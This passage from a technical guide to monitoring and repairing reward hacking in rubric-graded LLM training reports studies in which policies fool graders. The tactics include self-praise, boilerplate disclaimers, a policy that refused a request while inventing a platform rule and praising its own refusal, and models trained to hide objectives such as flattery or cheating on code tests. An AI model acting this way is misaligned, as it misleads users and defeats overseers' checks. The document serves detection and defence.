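Before the run, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that training won't use. At regular checkpoints, the policy answers all of them. The training grader and a reference grader from a different model family then score the same responses against the same propositions. The prompts must stay the same throughout, because higher scores on easier prompts could be mistaken for improvement in the policy.

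A reference grader that is too expensive for training can still be affordable for monitoring. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per token for their reference grader as for their training grader, so they could not afford to score every training response with it, but they could afford a check every 20 steps.

The developer should plot each proposition separately, because an average can hide large differences. At step 600 of the 8B science run by Yang and colleagues, the reference grader accepted 59.5% of the criteria requiring examples, 41.9% of those requiring comparisons and 0.5% of those requiring citations. An invented run with two propositions shows how an average can also hide a decline. Its figures are the percentages of responses each grader accepts.

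| Step | "Refuses", training grader | "Refuses", reference grader | "Hedges", training grader | "Hedges", reference grader | Reference average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 54 | 21 | 20 | 37 |
| 100 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 62 | 67 |
| 200 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 70 | 77 |
| 300 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 60 | 78 |

The reference average is still rising at step 300, but only because gains on "refuses" outweigh a ten-point fall in "hedges". With 300 prompts, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

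The developer should then read some of the responses that newly pass each proposition, the same ones the exploitation rate is based on. If most of the new passes on "hedges" end with the same sentence about consulting an expert, a reader will notice long before anyone could identify the cause from the statistics.

Mixing in older responses and hiding the step numbers helps keep readers from seeing exploitation merely because they expect it late in the run. Wang and colleagues did this with 120 responses from CHERRL, their environment with planted grading errors. Five of the researchers independently marked the planted shortcut in each response as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and all but one of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Unlike a developer in an ordinary run, however, they knew which shortcut to look for.

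### What diverging curves can and can't show

The size of the gap between two graders' scores is hard to interpret because a strict grader and a lenient one will disagree even about an untrained policy. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size and look for divergence, where one score rises while the other falls.

A short calculation shows why this is the better sign. If a proposition is true of a share θ of responses, a grader accepts

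$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

of them, where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. As long as both graders are better than chance and their error rates stay fixed, both scores must move in the same direction as θ. If they move in opposite directions by more than sampling noise, at least one grader's error rates have changed.

A widening gap between the training grader's score and a reference grader's is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the gap can also widen when the model really improves. Suppose both graders have a false-positive rate of 5%, but the training grader accepts 95% of responses with the property and a stricter reference grader, such as a panel that must agree unanimously, accepts only 70%. When the true share of responses with the property rises from 20% to 80%, the training grader's score goes from 23% to 77% and the reference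 grader's from 18% to 57%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20 without any exploitation.

The argument applies to one proposition at a time. In a rubric's total score, one proposition can improve while another gets worse. If two graders differ in how well they detect each proposition, their total scores can then diverge even though their error rates haven't changed. This is another reason to keep the propositions separate.

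Even on a single proposition, divergence between graders doesn't show which grader's error rates have changed. Human labels on a few dozen of the disputed responses would usually settle the question.

Curves that rise together can also mislead if both graders make the same mistake. Each of the three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, but their F1 scores against human experts were only about 80 out of 100. These figures aren't directly comparable because they use different measures and responses. Still, a high rate of agreement between leading models is not evidence of an equally high rate of correct verdicts.

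### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second grader. It compares the policy's normal answers with its answers when given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token of each response under the same policy, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

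$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Bigl[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\Bigr]$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of responses to each, and *o*ᵢⱼ is a response written with the rubric in view. ℓ is its average log-probability per token, given either the prompt alone or the prompt and the rubric. Suppose a response averages −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is −0.30, so removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to give the same kind of answer without the rubric as with it.

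This is informative only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and they were in both weak-grader runs. The panel gave the untrained model's rubric-guided answers 0.75 out of 1 in medicine and 0.65 in science, and the scores stayed high throughout training. No policy came close to those scores without seeing the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Δ kept moving towards zero until the end with the strong training grader, but stalled or reversed partway through with the weak one. Responses grew most in the weak-grader runs, where Δ stopped improving, so longer responses don't explain the difference.

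A developer can use the gap as a stopping signal by keeping the checkpoint where Δ is closest to zero. In every main run, that checkpoint was within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the medical runs with a weak grader, it was exactly at the peak for the 7B and 14B policies and 75 steps early for the 32B policy. Choosing checkpoints this way lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

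The matching peaks are more convincing than the correlations, since any two quantities that both improve early in a run will correlate strongly. The saving is small, because the panel's reward fell little after its peak. The evidence comes from one run per setting, all with Qwen2.5 policies.

The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, Δ kept improving to the end, yet judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the original model. A similar problem could arise if the policy misreads a proposition. If it adds a boilerplate disclaimer whenever the rubric asks for a hedge, training it to add disclaimers everywhere will move Δ towards zero. Before relying on the gap, a developer should have people check the rubric-guided answers, one proposition at a time.

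### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to identify the shortcut, which neither regrading nor the self-internalization gap can do. They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy exploited a planted preference. The agent can read the prompts, the rubrics, the responses at each step and the total score of each response. It isn't given the clean score or the bonus for the planted feature, so it has only the information a developer would have in an ordinary run.

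The agent compares responses from early and late in training and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference. It then writes code to count the shortcut at several checkpoints, narrows the search to the steps where the count rises, and reads high-scoring responses from around those steps. If the evidence supports none of the proposed shortcuts, it raises no alert.

Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on four different models. They also tested two simpler monitors that looked at 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, three responses at a time, and judged each checkpoint separately. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the step where exploitation began. The monitors' errors cover only the three runs in which they raised an alert.

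| Detector | Average error (steps) | Largest error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 82 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 84 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 104 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 45 | 136 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 46 | 180 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70 | 302 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 72 | 146 | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 100 | 188 | 3 |

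The detection agent's largest error, in estimating when the three-part format began, is less serious than it looks. The format spread so gradually that its plausible starting points run from step 301 to step 443, and the agent estimated step 383.

In all three medical runs, the monitors missed the shortcuts, which were warm closings, self-praise and phrases such as "feel free". A friendly closing is suspicious only when almost every late response has one and few early responses do, a pattern that a monitor judging each checkpoint separately can't detect. Showing the monitor the scores didn't help.

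The choice of checkpoints matters as much as comparing them. In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints. It detected the exploitation but dated it to step 631, more than 500 steps late. A person searching by hand can follow the successful agents' plan of finding a candidate shortcut, counting its occurrences at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely where the count climbs.

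The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than at describing what had changed. In one medical run, it blamed longer responses, although the evidence it cited was the phrase "feel free". With the other model, it described self-praise as a format template. A developer who relied on the agent's description without reading the evidence might fix the wrong problem.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. The agent also had the complete log, including what happened after exploitation began, while a live monitor would have only the log up to that point. At about five cents a run, the agent is cheap enough to use routinely, but these results support using it to direct a person's attention rather than to stop a run automatically.

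### Human labels for the finished model

After training, the developer needs human labels to measure how often the final policy's responses have each property, because every automatic score so far depends on a grader that could be wrong. The labellers work from the written definitions and don't see the graders' verdicts or which model wrote each response. The developer can mix in responses from the starting policy so that the same people label both sets under the same conditions.

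A random sample of the policy's responses shows how common the property is and how often the grader misses it. A sample of credited responses shows how much of the reward the policy deserved. The second sample has to be drawn separately because a random sample may contain too few credited responses. If the grader credits a proposition on only 5% of responses, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 credited ones, too few for a reliable estimate of undeserved credit. For a proposition that describes a fault, the second sample should come from responses in which the grader found no fault.

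The prompts should also be new, and some should come from a different source than the training prompts, because a policy may have learned a shortcut that appears only with certain topics or kinds of user. The developer should also score the responses with a grader that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint, because picking the best of 20 checkpoints by the reference grader's score is a mild form of optimisation against that grader.

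### Correcting the grader's score

Labelled responses can also correct the grader's score on a much larger unlabelled set. Solving the earlier expression for θ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

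Suppose the grader accepts 90% of the trained policy's responses and its true-positive rate is 95%. With the 5% false-positive rate measured on the gold set before training, the estimated share of responses that have the property is 0.85/0.90, or 94%. But if the false-positive rate on the policy's current responses is 60%, the estimate is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. Then 14% of responses lack the property instead of 6%, and so do about one in ten of the responses the grader accepts.

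Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when good responses become more or less common, provided the grader's verdict depends only on whether a response is good. Exploitation breaks this condition and raises the false-positive rate. It is safer to assume constant error rates when nothing is optimising against the grader. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 others.

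A grader's error rates measured on one model can be badly wrong for another, even when neither model was trained against the grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader's raw verdicts showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (a Youden's J of 0.09) and noticeably better on Qwen's (0.38). Comparing a policy before and after training has the same weakness, because the two versions also write differently.

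In the earlier hedging example, the grader accepted 93% of responses by the time disclaimers had overtaken real hedges. With the error rates from before training, the formula estimates a true rate of 103%, an impossible result that is a useful warning. The real figure is 45%. Measuring the error rates again doesn't make the formula reliable, because the grader now accepts 90% of responses with the property and 95% of those without it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. With the two rates this close, a one-point error in the observed rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

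Very low scores need the same suspicion. If a grader reports no disallowed content, the developer can't tell whether the policy is safe or the grader misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for customer-transaction agents, concludes that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

When the human labels come from a random sample of the current policy's responses, counting those labels directly is often better than correcting the grader's estimate. Suppose people label 400 such responses and find that 343 have the property and 57 don't. As before, the grader marks 95% of the first group and 60% of the second as having it. Even with 10,000 unlabelled responses, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected estimate a margin of about ±8 percentage points. The 400 labels alone give an estimate of 86% with a margin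 of about ±3.4 points. The corrected estimate has a larger margin because dividing by 0.35, the difference between the grader's two rates, nearly triples every error in the numerator.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++. It starts from the share of human-labelled responses that have the property, then adjusts it according to how the grader's pass rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled responses. When the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies on the human labels. But no formula can make up for a grader that is close to chance on one model's responses. In the biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right but put the difference at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

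### OpenAI's partly independent evaluation

The evaluation of Rule-Based Rewards shows how a team can reduce, but not eliminate, its dependence on the training grader. Mu and colleagues scored their policies automatically with the same propositions they had trained on, but they used new prompts, dropped the fitted weights and converted each probability to a yes-or-no verdict. They acknowledge that reusing the propositions could still produce correlated errors, so they added human raters and other classifiers.

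The human scores come from the team's blind evaluation, which also produced the refusal rates given earlier. The table gives the percentage of responses without disallowed content ("safe") and the percentage of harmless requests that the policy didn't refuse ("not refused").

| Policy trained with | Safe, human raters | Safe, automatic | Not refused, human raters | Not refused, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
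| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 87.0 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 99.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 |

The automatic and human evaluations rank the three policies in the same order on safety and on refusals. The automatic scores for Rule-Based Rewards are lower than the human ones, whereas one would expect them to be higher if the policy had learned to fool the grader. But the two evaluations used different sets of prompts, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure grading error. About 42% of the prompts in the automatic evaluation called for a hard refusal, compared with about 20% (70 of 353) of the prompts that people labelled, so the automatic safety test was probably harder.

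The mix of prompts also makes the human safety score look more reassuring than it is. Its standard errors correspond to about 330 responses per policy, most of them replies to harmless requests. For the Rule-Based Rewards policy, 2.7% of responses were unsafe, which would be about nine. If all nine were replies to the 70 dangerous requests, the policy gave disallowed content for about 13% of those requests.

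Three classifiers scored the same policies on the same 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which allows a cleaner comparison. The figures are the percentages of responses each classifier labeled safe.

| Policy trained with | Training propositions | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 69.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
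| Human safety data | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 |

Llama Guard 2, from Meta, is the most independent of the three, since OpenAI's moderation model also helped select the prompts and filter the training data. The Rule-Based Rewards policy scores 0.8 points higher under the training propositions than under Llama Guard. The policy trained on human safety data scores 1.1 points higher, even though it never trained against those propositions. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the Rule-Based Rewards policy learned to exploit its grader's errors on disallowed content, though such exploitation might not show up if Llama Guard shares those errors.

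The human raters checked whether each response complied or refused, but not whether a refusal was judgmental or contained a proper apology. The scores for refusal style therefore depend entirely on the training propositions, and a policy could imitate these style properties on the surface most easily.

### Audits for hidden objectives

All these checks start from a list of propositions. A policy may also have learned a behaviour that nobody thought to list, and finding it requires an open-ended search.

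The best-known test of such a search is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams who didn't know what it was to investigate. Three of them found it. This shows that people can uncover such an objective, but the test is hard to repeat because teams can't take part again once they know the answer.

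In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours resemble what a policy might learn from a faulty grader, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to admit to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

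Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful added tool raised the rate to 58% by using another model to generate many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but were less effective overall. One that steered the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models output false admissions of faults.

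The success of an audit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, audits found the hidden behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the time in the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

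Surface compliance should be relatively easy to find because it appears in ordinary responses. The agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion just by talking to the model. It had more trouble with behaviours that appeared only in particular settings. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this without a tool that made the models generate user messages, in which the user often claimed to be from Anthropic.

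Evidence alone wasn't always enough, either. For the models that cheated on code tests, one tool identified internal features related to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the specific cheat.

AuditBench may be easier than a real audit in one respect, because its researchers implanted each behaviour directly, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training can leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually. But the developer of a proposition grader can use the propositions, the grader's known errors and the training log to decide where to look, which the agent could not. For each proposition, an auditor can work out which response would pass with the least effort and search the policy's answers for it.

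## Choosing a repair

After an audit finds exploitation, the developer still has to decide whether to change the rubric, the grader, or both. Improving the grader won't make up for a missing criterion, and adding a criterion does little good if the grader misjudges it.

The easiest way to diagnose the problem is to collect about a hundred responses that earned high rewards but that readers consider poor, and have people check each credited proposition against its written definition. If the credit is wrong, the grader needs fixing. If the credit is right and the response is still poor, the rubric is missing something. If careful labellers disagree, the proposition is too loose, and its meaning needs to be settled before anyone attributes the error to the grader. Sometimes the verdicts and the rubric are both fine and the reward values are at fault, as when a policy abstains because abstaining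 earns more reward than answering.

### What a better grader leaves unsolved

The medical run with Mahmoud and colleagues' strong training grader is the clearest case of correct verdicts and poor answers. When their three reference models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if they could see the rubric, but the original on 78.4% if they could not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Even in the most favourable of the four main runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

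Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the grader to verify a claim, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

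Adding guesses to a response can raise its score even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. In a hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine each check for a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the response contain no false claims. A careful answer with four of the facts and no errors scores 5 out of 10. If the policy adds ten guesses, of which three match other listed facts and two are false, it loses the tenth criterion but scores 7. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the policy can lose that criterion only once.

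The evidence that the weighting caused the decline is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Responses that met more of the "contains something" criteria were longer and made more claims, and false claims increased over training. But nobody tested the cause directly by training a policy on the same rubrics with different weights. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a similar imbalance (76.1% against 22.5%), so having experts write the criteria doesn't remove it.

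### Stronger and better-trained graders

If people confirm that the verdicts are wrong, the best-supported repair is to replace the grader with a stronger one, although cost is a drawback. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, exploitation was far less common with the strong grader than with the weak one.

Fine-tuning can bring a cheaper model up to a similar standard. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked responses criterion by criterion and wrote down their reasons. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgements on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding verdicts that matched the annotators'. The model's F1 score against new human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 scored by OpenAI's o3-mini. *AdvancedIF* also reports that policies exploited the fine-tuned grader less than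 the original, but it supports this with an example and gives no rates.

A fine-tuned grader learns from responses that annotators have already labeled. As the policy's style changes, the developer will need to label some of its new responses and retrain the grader.

### Graders that reason before they score

A reasoning grader writes out its thinking before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when the grader is used to train a policy. They used scores from gpt-oss-120b, the reference grader, to train smaller Qwen3 graders, some of which reasoned and some of which didn't. They then used these smaller graders to train three policies. Each grader gave a response one overall score from 0 to 9, so the study doesn't test verdicts on propositions.

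The table shows how closely five of the training graders agreed with the reference grader before training (Krippendorff's alpha) and how the reference grader's scores changed during training.

| Training grader | Agreement | Reference scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Showed a similar pattern of exploitation |
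| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 0.860 | Showed a similar pattern of exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference grader's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference grader's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

A grader's agreement with the reference before training barely predicted the results of training. The third and fourth graders had equal agreement but led to opposite results, and the grader with the highest agreement was among those the policies exploited.

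The best-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was refusing requests and praising its own refusals, even though these figures make the last two graders look completely successful. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned this exact request. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

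Rewriting the reference grader's prompt several times to target the trick did not make the grader detect it. The trick also worked on a different grader with a different task. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, this policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Reasoning therefore made the training grader harder to fool, but the policy learned responses that fooled the stronger grader as well. A developer who monitored the run by regrading checkpoints would have seen both scores rise together. Only reading the responses exposed the problem. Narrow propositions might have helped, because a grader would struggle to mark "contains at least 350 words about habits" as true of a refusal, but the study didn't test them.

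Reasoning graders also require a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed 32 GPUs to run the grader and another 32 to train the policy. Their best 8B grader wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score. Versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens used less compute, but the policies trained with them did worse on average, and exploitation was most severe with the shortest reasoning.

### Splitting propositions and asking for quotations

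When a grader credits responses that meet only part of a compound criterion, a natural and easier repair is to split the criterion, though this has not been tested.

If a developer splits a compound criterion and averages the verdicts on its parts, a response can earn credit it shouldn't get. Suppose the criterion is "declines to explain how to open the lock and suggests a lawful alternative", and a response suggests calling the landlord and then gives the instructions. With equal weights, the average gives this response half the credit, when it should earn none. Multiplying the two verdicts gives it zero.

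Multiplying also makes the grader reject more good responses. If it recognises each part 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts a response with all three parts of a proposition only 86% of the time. In the earlier hedging example, disclaimers replaced real hedges because the grader accepted disclaimers more often, so a developer should measure the combined false-negative rate before training.

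He et al. provide some related evidence by comparing a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion (and 0 otherwise) with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The strict reward averaged 58.1% on their benchmark and the proportional one 53.6%. However, the benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours the strict reward. The proportional reward also did better in one of the three categories, which covers instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

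Another easy change is to make the grader quote the words that satisfy a proposition, and have a program check that the quotation appears in the response. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used this on responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Requiring quotations and telling the grader not to reward bare claims cut their average score from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the quotations lowered it only slightly more, to 0.40. These results don't compare the grades with human labels, so part of the drop could be because the grader became too strict.

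Requiring the grader to quote the response should help most when the grader infers a statement the response never makes, since there is nothing to quote. It should help less when the response touches the right topic but misses the point, because the grader can quote the irrelevant sentence. It won't stop the grader from mistaking a boilerplate disclaimer for a real hedge, and quotations can't show that a response lacks disallowed content.

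### Programs and restricted context

A program can sometimes make the final decision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei trained a model that answers questions about images, and gave their grader two kinds of criteria. If a program can check the criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, the grader only copies the value from the response, and the program compares it with the right answer. The grader judges the other criteria as usual.

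They also restrict the grader's input. It never includes the image, because the grader might work out the answer from it and credit a response that didn't give that answer. When the grader is copying a value, the input also leaves out the right answer. To test these choices, Yu and colleagues wrote 250 bad responses of each of four kinds. The table gives the false-positive rates in percent.

| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
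|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader also sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Grader also sees the right answers | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, all four settings were 94.6–95.3% accurate, so a normal gold set would not have distinguished them. The improvements are modest, and the full method still accepted 18% of the adversarial cases.

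One of their design rules carries over well to text. The program should check a value taken from the response, never a judgement made by the grader. If the grader outputs "true" for "the response gives a reason for its doubt" and a program confirms that the output is "true", the grade is no more reliable than before. For a hedge, the grader could copy out the stated probability and the claim it belongs to, and a program could confirm that both appear in the response. For an abstention, the grader could copy out what the response says is missing before seeing the reference explanation. Deciding whether the doubt is reasonable would still require judgement.

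### Rubric Dropout

The repairs so far try to make individual verdicts more accurate. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed, leaves the grader alone and changes which verdicts count. At each training step it ignores a random fraction *f* of each rubric's criteria:

$$r_{\text{dropout}} = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j m_j\,w_j}$$

This is the usual weighted average of verdicts with a mask added. The mask *m*ⱼ is 1 if the step keeps criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The grader still judges every criterion in one call, so dropout adds no grading compute.

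All responses to a prompt share the same mask within a step. With separate masks, GRPO would compare rewards within the group that were based on different criteria. Suppose two identical responses meet the first two of four criteria and fail the others. A shared mask always gives them the same reward. But if one is scored on only the first two criteria and the other on only the last two, they score 1 and 0, and training would reinforce one and discourage the other.

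Yang and colleagues reason that when criteria are dropped at random, a shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", stops earning reliable reward. If one response leads its group by one criterion worth 1 point and another leads by ten criteria worth 0.1 each, dropping half the criteria leaves both with an average lead of 0.5 points. But the first response's lead is always either 0 or 1, while the second's usually stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Dropout makes narrow advantages noisier than broad ones, but no smaller on average. That might slow exploitation but isn't guaranteed to prevent it, and Yang and colleagues present the argument only as intuition.

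The table shows the reference grader's average score late in training (steps 400–600), in percent.

| Policy and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
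| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout are 7 points on ResearchQA and 3 on HealthBench-Hard, mostly because scores decline less after their peak. The best checkpoints with dropout scored between 0.6 points below and 3.3 points above the best without it, so a developer who already regrades checkpoints and keeps the best one has less to gain. Dropout also leaves much of the exploitation in place. At step 600 of the 8B science runs, the share of criteria that only the training grader accepted was 34.7% with half the criteria dropped and 43.4% without dropout.

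The 3-point gain on HealthBench-Hard is fragile. It comes from the 4B policy. Yang and colleagues ran the 50% setting twice for that policy, and the second run averaged 23.1%, about the same as the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing because every policy size improved at both settings, although each figure comes from a single run.

In a wider sweep with the 8B medical policy, every fraction from 20% to 50% beat the baseline, while 60% ended half a point below it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria left at 60% no longer cover everything that matters. That is plausible, but half a point is well within the difference between the two repeated runs, so the result isn't evidence of a sharp limit, though it is a reason to stay at 30–50%.

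Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. One medical rubric has three differently worded criteria for the same fact, that an elbow injury becomes rare in children over about five. If dropout removes each one independently with 50% probability, it removes all three only one time in eight. Otherwise, the remaining criteria still reward the same sentence. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of policy and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4B medical policy and uses only the later run of each method. Averaging both runs reduces it to less than a point.

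The opposite approach is to give more weight to informative criteria. POW3R does this by favouring criteria on which the responses in a group receive different verdicts, since a criterion that every response passes gives the policy no training signal. It averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, 1.2 points below the baseline with no repair, and was behind that baseline at every checkpoint Yang and colleagues compared. A likely reason is that verdicts vary most when about half the responses have a feature, so a criterion that rewards a shortcut gets extra weight just as the shortcut is spreading. Yang and colleagues ran the method only once, in a simplified version without its smoothing or its balancing between categories. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about the idea, but it doesn't establish how well the full method works.

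Dropout needs care with short safety rubrics. In the locked-flat example, when the grader got "refuses" wrong, the verdict on "complies" kept the apology with instructions from winning. If a training step dropped "complies", that response would beat the plain refusal by 3.78 to 2.63. Developers should exempt such propositions from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but have not tested. Their medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so dropping some matters much less.

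### Finding gaps in a rubric before training

When the verdicts are right but the answers are poor, the developer has to change the rubric, ideally before training. The easiest way to test a rubric is to write a bad response and see how well it scores.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) does this with questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, so an honest response has to admit that. In one example, a model-generated rubric scored the honest answer 64 points lower than an answer asserting a probability of exactly 0.0%. A policy trained on that rubric would learn to sound certain, no matter how accurate the grader was. This was a single recorded case, but anyone rewarding hedges or abstentions can run the same test on their own rubrics.

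Human revision tends to make generated rubrics stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of rubrics for agent safety, compared generated rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 training tasks and concluded that people mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague. *RubricArmor* searches for such defects automatically and repairs them before training, an approach it presents as complementary to dropout. *Chasing the Tail* recommends building rubrics from differences among very good responses. It argues that over-optimisation comes from rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, the kinds of answers a policy produces after long training.

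### Criteria against known tricks

Some tricks appear only after training starts. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues saw the policy add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against artefacts such as long self-evaluations and the other against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem and that the problem returned when they removed the criteria, but they again give examples instead of rates.

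*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites another case of self-praise from an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). Policies in that paper learned to describe their own advice as the most relevant, and graders often accepted the claim.

The fix from He and colleagues probably worked largely because their reward is strict, so a response that fails any criterion loses the whole reward. In a weighted average, one extra criterion may be too weak. Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, one of them against self-praise. If self-praise persuades the grader to credit three criteria that the response fails, the response gains 3/30 and loses 1/30, so self-praise still raises its reward by 2/30. A criterion against a known trick should therefore be able to cancel the whole reward. Yu and colleagues do this for repetitive text and for responses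 that mix languages.

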